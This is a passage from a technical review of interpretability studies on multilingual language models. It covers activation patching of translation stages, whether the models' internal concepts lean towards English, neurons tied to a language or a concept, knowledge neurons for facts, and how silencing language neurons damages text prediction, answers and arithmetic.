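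Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that the model translates well for one language pair but badly for another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Each prompt contained five example translations and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the last token's vector at a single layer from the successful run into the failing one, then let the model write its translation.

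An improvement could come from the content of the sentence or from a general signal, such as an instruction to write English. To separate the two, they compared four sources for the copied vector, which they call donors:

| Donor | What the failing run receives |
|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the successful run on the same sentence |
| Shuffled | The vector from a successful run on a different sentence |
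| Mean | The average vector of all the successful runs |
| Mean difference | Its own vector plus the average difference between successful and failing runs |

Only the matched donor adds information about the sentence. The translation scores are chrF++ scores, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the letters and words of a translation match a reference.

The signal to write English appeared first. In six pairs of directions where the successful one was into English, the donors had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 15, the matched donor raised the score against the English reference by 8.0 points and the shuffled donor raised it by 7.8. At layer 16, each raised it by 28.5 points, and the other two donors did at least as well. The copied vector at layer 16 therefore carried a signal to write English but no measurable information about the sentence. Depending on the pair, 68% to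 94% of the outputs were in English, although the prompt still contained five examples in another language.

Content appeared one layer later. To isolate it, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs of directions with the same target language, so that the patch could not change the language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points and the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, the two donors had differed by only 0.43 points. The result was clearer on a reading test with four answer options, which used questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. Accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with the shuffled and mean donors stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

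From layer 20, the mean donor scored higher than the matched donor on chrF++, but not on a second metric that measures meaning. Qian and Scherrer therefore interpret the higher chrF++ score as a difference in wording.

Most target languages other than English took effect only at layers 22 to 24. The evidence for this stage is weaker because the patch often failed to change the language. At best, it switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish, and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The logit lens, which reads a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer, supports the timing. In translations from English to Russian, the combined probability of Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 0.10 through layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33.

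The order was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Final non-English language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The stages are less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, where the English signal built up gradually over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor was already slightly better than the shuffled one at layer 13.

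Qian and Scherrer call the first stage an English default, but the donors in that test came from prompts that asked for English. The result therefore shows that a request for English takes effect early, not that the model prepares to write English whatever the prompt asks for. A successful run into German also took effect early. The logit lens gives more direct evidence of a default. In translations from English to Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of common English words such as articles and prepositions rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03. But because English was also the source language in that test, some of the signal may come from the source text.

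The order of language and content may also depend on the task. A translation prompt names the target language right before the position the researchers patched, while the content must come from earlier tokens. Dumas and colleagues also found language before concept in translation, but they note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when models recalled facts. The layer numbers show when information reaches the last token, and the model may have computed it earlier at another position.

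### Is the common space English?

The dispute began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of models whose training text was about 90% English. The models had to translate single words, repeat them or fill a gap in a sentence. When a model translated the French *fleur* into Chinese, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer version, no language dominated through layer 40, English did from layers 41 to 70, and Chinese did after that.

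Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to other words, because so much of its training text was English. They did not interpret these results as translation through English, despite the resemblance. The logit lens detects only the part of a vector that points towards the output weights of particular words. This part was small in the middle layers and grew sharply only when Chinese words replaced English ones in the lens's output. On this view, "flower" is the nearest label for a concept that the model does not store as an English word.

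Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) strengthened the case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. Using full sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, they found that words with substantial meaning appeared in a form close to English before the model converted them into the target language. When they steered the models by adding vectors to their activations, vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors computed in the language of the input and output. The steering result is stronger evidence than logit lens results because it shows what changes the model's behaviour. It is still compatible with the account of Wendler and colleagues, since a vector computed from English would also be the best match for concepts that lean towards English.

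Other studies suggest that the lean follows the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with Swallow, a Llama model trained further on Japanese, and LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Llama's middle layers favoured English words, but Swallow's gave Japanese words a noticeable probability. In LLM-jp, English nearly disappeared when the task was to repeat a Japanese word or fill a gap. Trinley and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese favoured Chinese words in most layers, even when translating from English. Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, gave some probability to several languages at once. When it translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words appeared too, although English remained the strongest.

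English therefore cannot be a necessary part of the common space in every multilingual model. But these comparisons rely on the logit lens, and Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) showed in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* that the choice of method matters a great deal. They applied several methods to the same vectors in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides the logit lens, they used the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, and a statistical model that learns the region where each language's vectors usually lie and assigns a new vector to the closest region.

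The logit lens gave English the most probability. The statistical model gave it much less and favoured the languages of the task, especially in the third quarter of the network. The two methods often identified different main languages for the same vector, and this happened throughout the training of two models with public snapshots.

Bayazit and colleagues point out that no one can observe a model's internal language directly, so the methods cannot be checked against a correct answer. Each method also has a known bias. The statistical model is trained on text in each language, so any remaining trace of the input language shifts its answer towards that language. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, which can hide an intermediate step through English, so Wendler and colleagues did not use it.

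The patching experiments provide evidence on the dispute but don't settle it. The averaging result of Dumas and colleagues rules out a separate concept of "book" for each language, but not a shared space made of English words, because if German, Russian and Chinese inputs all led to the English "book", their average would work just as well. Qian and Scherrer's results are some evidence against a shared space made of English words. The signal to write English arrived before the content and was the same for every sentence, which suggests that the model handles English as an output language separately from the sentence's meaning.

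The better-supported account is that a model's concepts lean towards its dominant training language, which explains both the English words in Llama's middle layers and the Japanese ones in Swallow's. A sharper test would use distinctions for which English lacks separate words. French *savoir* and *connaître* both become "know" in English, but Spanish makes the same distinction with *saber* and *conocer*. A model that translated between French and Spanish through the English word would have to recover the difference from context. Dumas and colleagues note that their own work did not cover concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

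## Neurons that respond to a concept in only one language

Most of the methods described so far miss a neuron that responds to "small" in French but not in English. LAPE rejects it because it is inactive on most French text. Riemenschneider and Frank's concept test can put it on the French list for "small", but that list also includes the neurons that respond to "small" in every language. To find concept-and-language neurons, researchers need a crossed design, testing every concept in every language and comparing all the combinations.

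### A crossed design

Suppose a researcher measures the average activation of three imaginary neurons on sentences about "small" and "hot" in English and French:

| What the neuron responds to | English "small" | English "hot" | French "small" | French "hot" | Additive prediction for French "small" | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Small" in French only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| French, and separately "small" | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
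| "Small" in French and "hot" in English | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The additive prediction is the activation the neuron would have if its responses to language and concept simply added up. For concept $c$ in language $l$, it is

$$\hat a_{c,l} = \bar a_c + \bar a_l - \bar a$$

Here $\bar a_c$ is the neuron's average for the concept over both languages, $\bar a_l$ is its average for the language over both concepts, and $\bar a$ is its overall average. The formula subtracts the overall average because the other two terms both include it. The neuron that responds to "small" only in French averages 2 for French, 2 for "small" and 1 overall, so the prediction is 3. Its actual activation is 4, which is 1 more than predicted.

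Separate tests for language and concept would show that this neuron prefers French and prefers "small", but they would show the same for the neuron in the middle row, which responds to all French text. They miss the neuron for French "small" and English "hot", which averages 2 for each language and each concept and so seems to have no preference.

With only two concepts and two languages, the excess has the same size in all four cells and only its sign changes, so the researcher also needs the activations to tell which combination the neuron responds to. Larger grids are more informative. If a neuron has an activation of 4 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, its excess in that cell is $4(1-1/C)(1-1/L)$ for $C$ concepts and $L$ languages. With six concepts and nine languages, the excess is about 2.96, while the neuron's average activation is only 0.67 for that language and 0.44 for that concept.

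Gated neurons can easily produce this pattern because they multiply two values. Suppose the gate opens only on French text, with a value of 2, and the second value is 2 for "small" and 0 for "hot". The product is then 4 for French "small" and 0 for French "hot" and for either concept in another language. A study that counts positive gate values would label this neuron a general French neuron.

A neuron that shows an excess could still be detecting the word *petit* rather than the concept. The researcher can check this with synonyms such as *minuscule*, and with phrases such as *petit déjeuner* ("breakfast"), where *petit* does not mean "small". Each cell also needs several sentences, so that the researcher can compare the excess with the ordinary variation between sentences.

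### Antonyms in nine languages

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports an experiment in which researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages (54 prompts). They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the scores of the model's five most likely next tokens, a quantity called attribution, and kept neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total on a prompt.

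A neuron's score for Arabic was its AUROC, the probability that its attribution is higher on a random Arabic prompt than on a random prompt in another language. An AUROC of 0.5 means no relation to Arabic, and 1 means every Arabic prompt ranks above every prompt in another language. Neurons were scored for the six words in the same way. Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded language, and tens encoded a word or a property such as temperature.

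Because language and word are tested separately, the tests would miss a neuron that contributes only to the Arabic prompt about "small". Such a neuron contributes to one of the six Arabic prompts and ties with the other languages on the rest. Counting ties as half, its AUROC would be 0.58 for Arabic and 0.56 for "small", far below the cut-off of 0.9 that the researchers used for closer study. They did not test combinations of language and word. Their grid includes each combination, but with only one prompt for each, they could not separate a real effect from a quirk of the prompt.

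The Arabic neurons come closer to responding to a concept in only one language, if grammatical categories count as concepts. The neuron tied to Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes, which is in the last layer, supplied an average of 9.4% of the output score on Arabic prompts and 0.01% on the others. The researchers suggest that language neurons may handle different parts of writing a language, such as producing words of a particular part of speech. The antonym prompts can't test this properly because nearly all the answers are adjectives.

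Each neuron may handle only part of a language, which would explain why no single neuron controls the output language. In the same study's state-capitals task, changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

The study's clearest candidates for neurons tied to a concept in one language come from a different task, in which the base model had to choose verbs that agree with English subjects. One neuron has negative activations on English plural subjects such as "they" and, less consistently, positive activations on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of the verb "can". Another is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A third is positive on plural nouns in several languages, so it looks shared across languages. The researchers inferred these roles from the examples that activate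 each neuron most strongly, not from a crossed test.

### Facts in one language or several

Most work on concepts tied to one language concerns facts, such as the capital of Tanzania. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons behind such facts in English and Chinese. They used m-BERT, a multilingual model that fills in blanks, and m-GPT, which predicts the next word.

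Their method starts with a question such as "The capital of Tanzania is ___". It moves a neuron's activation from a baseline value $w'$ to its actual value $w$ and adds up the effect on the probability $P$ of the correct answer:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = (w - w')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P\big(w' + \alpha(w-w')\big)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

Neurons with a high score are the fact's knowledge neurons in that language. Chen and colleagues call a neuron language-independent if it is a knowledge neuron for the same fact in both English and Chinese.

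They then tested the lists by suppressing or strengthening the neurons. For each operation, they divided the average change in the probability of the right answer by the average change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. A score of 2 means that the two operations together affected the fact no more than an unrelated one.

| Neurons changed | m-BERT, English data | m-GPT, English data | m-BERT, Chinese data | m-GPT, Chinese data |
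|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the same language | 4.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Found in the other language | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| On both lists | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| Both lists, one after the other | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Changing the neurons found for a fact in one language affected that fact in the other language barely more than it affected unrelated facts. This suggests that the two models store many facts separately in English and Chinese. Chen and colleagues emphasise the high scores for neurons found in both languages, but those scores were high only in the Chinese data. In the English data, these neurons scored little above 2, and changing the neurons found in each language in turn worked better.

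Chen and colleagues also describe degenerate knowledge neurons, which act as backups for one another. Suppressing either neuron in a pair hardly lowers the probability of the right answer, but suppressing both lowers it a lot. The researchers also found such pairs in BERT and GPT-2, which are monolingual, so the backups can't all be copies of the same fact in different languages. Testing neurons one at a time is therefore risky, because if silencing one neuron for a French fact has no effect, a backup may have taken over.

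Studies of larger models found more sharing. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model for each of several relations, the types of link that facts express. Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the other languages tested (German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese). These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a model could share the general idea of a relation across languages and still store particular facts separately.

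In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the search for shared fact neurons to seven languages and several phrasings of each question. They point out that keeping only the neurons on every language's list leaves fewer neurons with each added language. Instead, they gave each neuron a score that rises with its average importance across languages and falls as that importance varies more between languages. A neuron that matters in only one language therefore scores low.

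Erasing the shared neurons for a fact in LLaMA3-8B succeeded 68% of the time on average across the seven languages, compared with 41% for random neurons. But the edited model gave the same answer as before to only about 10% of unrelated questions, so much of the apparent success may come from general damage to the model.

### How common these neurons are

None of these studies used a crossed test to count neurons that respond to a concept in only one language, so the share of such neurons in a model is unknown. The closest measurements are indirect.

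Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, compared m-BERT's neurons for the same fact across 30 languages. For each fact, they compared each neuron's value with its average on other facts of the same type, and kept the 50 neurons that differed most. This should remove most neurons that respond to a language or a type of fact in general.

The average Jaccard overlap between two languages was 0.24, so about 19 of the 50 neurons on each language's list were the same. The other 31 are candidates for neurons that respond to a fact in one language but not the other, although some may have narrowly missed the other language's list. Sharing also varied from fact to fact. For a question about where William Pitt the Younger worked, English and German had similar activity patterns, as did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs differed from each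 other. English and Chinese often overlapped on facts whose answers use the same token, such as "Google". Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba use "language-independent" for facts stored separately in each language, while Chen and colleagues use it in the opposite sense.

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) tested whether a neuron's language selectivity depends on the content of the text. They gave BLOOMZ-7B, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, the same inputs in ten languages. For each input, they sorted neurons into those active on the last token in all ten languages, in some, in one or in none. Across a set of factual questions, almost no neuron stayed in the same category.

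Concept-and-language neurons would behave this way, since a neuron for "small" in French is active only in French on some inputs and in no language on others. But the test is so strict that small fluctuations around zero could produce the same result without any such neurons. If a neuron has a 99% chance of keeping its category on each input, it has only a 0.7% chance of keeping it on all of 500 independent inputs. It would be more informative to measure how often a neuron that is active in only one language is active in the same language on other inputs, and whether those inputs share a meaning.

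### Why the strongest examples mislead

Many researchers judge a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most. In the crossed design above, the neuron for "small" in French and the neuron that responds separately to French and to "small" both reach their highest activation, 4, on French sentences about "small". Their strongest examples could therefore be identical, even though only the second neuron also responds to other French text.

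The mix of languages in the text collection can also make a shared neuron look specific to one language. Suppose 90% of the collection is English and a neuron responds equally to "small" in every language. Its ten strongest examples would all be English about 35% of the time, and a researcher could mistake it for a neuron that responds only to the English word.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* relies on automatic descriptions, which a language model writes from examples that strongly activate each neuron. The descriptions often miss the neuron's role in a task. The Arabic neuron whose description mentions religious or formal text contributed to every Arabic prompt about everyday adjectives. A neuron described in terms of Dutch articles and conjunctions perfectly separated German prompts from the rest, although none of the prompts were in Dutch. In an addition task,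 a neuron described as responding to years in texts about US presidents or history contributed almost only when the sum ended in 7. The years in its description, 2017 and 1797, end in 7, but a reader would probably not notice this without the addition results.

Measuring a neuron's response across a whole range of inputs avoids this problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) plots the activation of each number-responsive neuron in Llama-3.1-8B against the size of the number, once for digits and once for number words. The two curves nearly coincide (correlation 0.96), which is good evidence that the neurons respond to quantity and not to particular tokens. For languages, the equivalent is to plot a neuron's activation on many concepts, with one curve per language. A shared neuron would have matching curves, a general French neuron would have a French curve that is higher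 throughout, and a neuron for "small" in French would have a single peak on the French curve.

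## What silencing a language's neurons damages

Researchers test whether a language depends on the neurons selected for it by silencing them and measuring how much worse the model becomes at that language and at others. When the model only has to predict text, performance usually drops most in the intended language. Damage to other languages can be much larger when the model has to write answers or solve problems.

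### Reading a damage matrix

Researchers arrange the results in a damage matrix, with a row for each set of silenced neurons and a column for each language they test. This imaginary example shows the rise in average NLL per token:

| Neurons silenced | Tested on French | Tested on Spanish | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Japanese | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

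The diagonal shows the on-target damage, and the other cells show the off-target damage. Silencing the French neurons also harms Spanish, but silencing the Japanese neurons harms almost only Japanese.

A selectivity ratio condenses the matrix into one number. If $D_{kj}$ is the damage to language $j$ from silencing the neurons of language $k$, and there are $L$ languages, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\sum_k D_{kk}}{\sum_k \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{j\neq k} D_{kj}}$$

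In the example, the diagonal sums to 3.60. The average off-target damage is 0.16 in the first row, 0.21 in the second and 0.02 in the third, which sums to 0.39, so the ratio is 9.2. The ratio varies widely between rows. It is 75 for the Japanese row and 4.3 for the Spanish row.

The ratio also becomes unstable when off-target damage is close to zero. Armstrong and colleagues report ratios from 37 in Llama-3.2-3B to nearly 600 in Mistral-7B. The average off-target damage was −0.060 nats in the first model and +0.006 in the second, so the gap between the ratios comes mostly from tiny denominators. The negative value means that silencing the targeted neurons damaged the other domains slightly less than silencing random neurons did.

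Silencing any few thousand neurons may do some harm, so the usual baseline is a comparison with random neurons. Armstrong and colleagues silence an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and subtract the resulting damage from every cell. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* adds a stricter control, which takes random neurons from the same layers and shifts each one's gate value by as many standard deviations as the ablation shifted the selected neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random neurons raised the target language's NLL by 0.013 on average, against 1.198 for the selected ones, and harmed the other languages just as much as the target. The large damage therefore depends on which neurons are changed, not just on the size of the change.

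### Damage to text prediction

Tang and colleagues set the activations of their LAPE neurons to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of recent Wikipedia text per language. In LLaMA-2 7B, silencing a language's neurons mostly harmed the model's performance in that language. BLOOM, Mistral and two other models showed the same pattern. The main exception was Chinese and Japanese, where silencing either language's neurons also harmed the other.

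Perplexity does not show which ability the model has lost. Tang and colleagues prompted LLaMA-2 70B in simplified Chinese to describe the feelings of a climber on the summit of Everest. With its Chinese neurons silenced, the model still wrote about the climb, but in traditional characters mixed with English phrases. It stayed on topic but lost control of the script and language, which fits the idea that many of these neurons help choose words in the last layers.

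Zhao and colleagues caused much more complete damage with far fewer units. They silenced about 0.13% of the neurons in Mistral and in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2, counting rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons too. They scored the models' summaries of French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian articles by their overlap with reference summaries. The average score fell from 26.6 to 0.4 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.2 in Mistral, while silencing random neurons made no difference. They tested each language only after silencing its own neurons, so the experiment doesn't show how much silencing one language's neurons damages the others.

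Armstrong and colleagues set 2% of a model's neurons to zero for each of four domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code) and measured the damage to all four as the increase in negative log-likelihood (NLL). After subtracting the random baseline, the average damage to the targeted domain was 1.82 nats in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.19 in Llama-3.2-3B and 3.37 in Mistral-7B, while the average damage to the other domains stayed within 0.06 nats of zero. The largest damage was to Chinese in Mistral-7B, at 8.58 nats, and the same ablation damaged English by 0.013 nats. Guessing uniformly among Mistral's roughly 33,000 tokens would give an NLL of about 10.4, so after the ablation the model predicted Chinese little better than chance, if at all.

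The study's design partly explains this nearly perfect diagonal. The study includes no closely related languages, and its texts come from different kinds of source. The researchers describe a single sample of 96 passages per domain, so they probably selected and tested the neurons on the same text, which would strengthen the diagonal. The distribution-aware study avoided this by testing on separate Wikipedia text and on FLORES+.

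Text in a language also reflects the culture of the people who write it. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two in Llama-3.1-8B by silencing language neurons, culture neurons and neurons on both lists. Culture neurons that were not also language neurons accounted for about 76% of the damage from silencing all the culture neurons. Damage to other languages and cultures stayed small. A language's text can therefore become harder to predict because the model has lost some knowledge of the text's subject matter.

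### Zero or the other languages' average

The distribution-aware study tested two ways of silencing a neuron, setting its gate value to zero and replacing it with the neuron's average over the other languages. The choice changes the results a great deal. The table shows the on-target rise in NLL on Wikipedia text in Llama-3.1-8B, for 4,587 LAPE neurons and for the 2,972 single-language neurons that the study's own method selects:

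| Language | LAPE, zero | LAPE, average | Distribution-aware, zero | Distribution-aware, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.332 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.075 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.918 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.336 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 2.169 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

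The study's main result is that the neurons its method selects cause 4.9 times as much on-target damage per neuron as LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES+. For both figures, the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with their average. With the same replacement, the new method's neurons cause about 2.1 times as much total damage as LAPE's, but they cause slightly less when the researchers use zero instead. The per-neuron measure also favours a smaller set if damage levels off as the set grows.

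English shows the difference most clearly. Neither replacement causes measurable damage when applied to LAPE's English neurons. The distribution-aware English neurons have an average gate value of about 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so setting them to zero changes very little on English. Setting them to about 0.69 raises the English NLL by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia text and 1.87 on FLORES+.

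The researchers take this as evidence that English depends on these neurons. But besides removing a signal, the replacement gives the neurons the values they would have on French or Chinese text, which may lead the model to predict words from another language. The same kind of replacement made a small Llama model switch to fluent English in Verma and colleagues' Hindi experiment. The English result therefore shows that these neurons can disrupt English when they take values from other languages, but not that English text needs anything they add.

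The same doubt applies to French and Spanish, where setting the neurons to their average value does about four times (French) and eleven times (Spanish) as much damage as setting them to zero. The researchers describe the two interventions as similar for every language except English, but this is roughly true only for the neurons LAPE finds, not for those found by their own method.

For Chinese, by contrast, silencing the 27 neurons that the distribution-aware method selects for that language alone had almost no effect. Silencing the 232 neurons that Chinese shares with Japanese raised the NLL by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A researcher who tested only the neurons labelled "Chinese" would wrongly conclude that no neurons are important for the language.

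The study also compares the neurons on both methods' lists with those that only LAPE selects, to find where off-target damage comes from. Silencing the 989 shared neurons causes on average 0.265 nats of on-target damage and 0.001 nats of off-target damage. Silencing the 3,598 neurons that only LAPE selects causes 0.103 nats on-target and 0.021 nats off-target. Most of LAPE's off-target damage in Llama-3.1-8B thus comes from neurons that the new method does not select. Averaged over the seven languages, the selectivity ratio was 274 for the new method's neurons and 23 for LAPE's.

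### Damage to answers and arithmetic

Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer translated questions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Silencing the French neurons lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, while silencing random neurons lowered it only to 3.35. The matrix below shows how many points each language lost compared with the random baseline:

| Neurons silenced | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
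|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.39 | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| French | 0.49 | 1.72 | 1.06 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 1.65 | 1.34 | 0.39 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| Vietnamese | 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Indonesian | 0.51 | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The diagonal is still visible but much weaker than it was for perplexity. Silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the score for French more than for Spanish, and silencing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the scores for French, Spanish and Indonesian more than for Vietnamese. The scores are noisy, since silencing random neurons moved them by up to 0.26 points, but 24 of the 30 off-target drops are larger than that.

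The selectivity ratio of this matrix is about 2.2. Armstrong and colleagues built similar matrices for four groups of school and university subjects, using accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and never found a ratio above 2.4. They took this as evidence that the models have no specialised neurons for subjects. The two measures are too different to compare closely, but the judged answers do not support the claim that silencing one language's neurons leaves the other languages intact. One likely reason is that each token in a written answer depends on the tokens before it, so a single slip into another language can spoil the whole text, whereas the perplexity test supplies the correct text at every step.

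Silencing code neurons also made the models worse at arithmetic word problems in English. Armstrong and colleagues tested their three models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level exercises. Compared with silencing random neurons, silencing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 24.0 in Llama-3.2-3B and 16.0 in Mistral-7B. The Llama model got only 5.3% of the answers right. Average damage to text prediction outside the target domain had been close to zero in these same models, so a low average there doesn't rule out the loss of an ability.

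Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on code neurons. Their code sample consists of short programming exercises full of numbers, operators and step-by-step instructions, so the neurons may respond to these features wherever they occur.

Silencing the Chinese neurons lowered the Llama model's score on the same problems by 10.0 points, and silencing the English ones lowered it by 13.3. In the other two models, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.3. The proposed explanation for the Chinese result is that some models were trained on more Chinese mathematics, so their Chinese neurons also carry mathematics. That explanation fits poorly, because Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was probably trained on the most Chinese mathematics, yet it lost only 1.3 points.

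Chance could plausibly explain some of these effects. With 150 problems and an accuracy near 30%, the standard error of a score is almost 4 percentage points. The researchers tested only one random set of neurons, and silencing it changed the models' scores by 5 to 8 points, upwards in one case. The effect on code is too large to be explained by this variation, but the effect on Chinese in one model may be due to chance.

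The distribution-aware study used larger tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the neurons it identified lowered accuracy on 900 multiple-choice reading questions by 4.9 points in the target language, compared with 2.8 points for LAPE's neurons. On 250 arithmetic problems per language, the losses were 9.4 and 7.0 points. Silencing either set of neurons changed average accuracy in the other languages by less than one point, so the damage was much more clearly limited to the target language than in the judged answers of LLaMA-2 70B.

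Silencing the French neurons raised NLL on French text by an average of 1.2 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 3.3. But the model kept more than three quarters of the margin by which its reading accuracy had exceeded the 25% expected from guessing. Predicting French text seems to depend on these neurons more than understanding it does.

### The objection from necessity

In *CRANE*, Le and Li object that none of this follows from a neuron's activity. To show this, they silenced LAPE neurons and their own relevance-selected neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in three languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

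| Neurons silenced | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| *CRANE*, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| *CRANE*, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| *CRANE*, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

The LAPE neurons look unnecessary here. Silencing the Vietnamese ones slightly raised the Vietnamese score, and silencing random sets of the same size did more harm.

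Le and Li's own neurons clearly matter, but they are far from specific to one language. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered the English score by 10.6 points, about as much as silencing the English set did (11.0). The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Silencing the Vietnamese set removed all of the model's above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese, about two thirds of it in Chinese and half of it in English. Silencing the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by only 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 for random neurons. Each language has a different test, so part of the variation between languages may come from difficulty or subject matter.

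The damage was more selective when Le and Li silenced the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B-Chat, the instruction-tuned version of the model. Silencing the Vietnamese set lowered scores by 12.0 points in Vietnamese, 2.9 in English and 2.2 in Chinese. The base model's scores started only 10 to 20 points above guessing, so some of its losses in other languages may reflect how fragile those scores were.

The distribution-aware study also supports the objection for English, since silencing LAPE's English neurons did no harm there. The objection holds less well for other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of LAPE's Japanese neurons with the other languages' average lowered Japanese arithmetic scores by 23.6 points, and the same replacement for the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese reading scores by 4.6 points. Tang and colleagues found that silencing LAPE neurons raised perplexity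 in LLaMA-2 7B, the same model in which Le and Li saw no loss of accuracy.

The two findings on LLaMA-2 7B are compatible if the neurons help the model produce Vietnamese words but contribute little to choosing among four written answers. Le and Li also tested free writing, and silencing LAPE's Vietnamese neurons did not lower the Vietnamese score. But that score started at 1.9 on a scale with a minimum of 1, so it had little room to fall. Their general point holds, but results from one small model with weak scores in two of the three languages are not enough to show that neurons selected by activity are usually unnecessary.

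### What makes collateral damage larger or smaller

Silencing one language's neurons can also damage related languages because they share neurons. When Tang and colleagues silenced a progressively larger set of French neurons, up to a selection of 10% of all neurons, Spanish was the only other language whose perplexity clearly rose. The damage should be greater between more closely related languages. Gurgurov and colleagues found so much overlap between Swedish and Danish in Llama-3.1-8B that silencing the Swedish neurons would also silence about three quarters of the Danish ones.

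*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), which introduced Zhang and colleagues' variant of LAPE, reports the effect of silencing neurons shared by several languages along with those specific to one. Silencing the shared neurons did further damage in the target language but had little effect on any other single language, apparently because each language shares its neurons with many others.

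Neurons that respond to every language are the most damaging to remove. In BLOOMZ-7B, Wang and colleagues found that silencing neurons active in all their languages cost more accuracy than silencing those active in one language or in some. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared such neurons in 20 models, using Zhao and colleagues' detection method on six languages. For each language, they divided the rise in perplexity by the number of silenced neurons:

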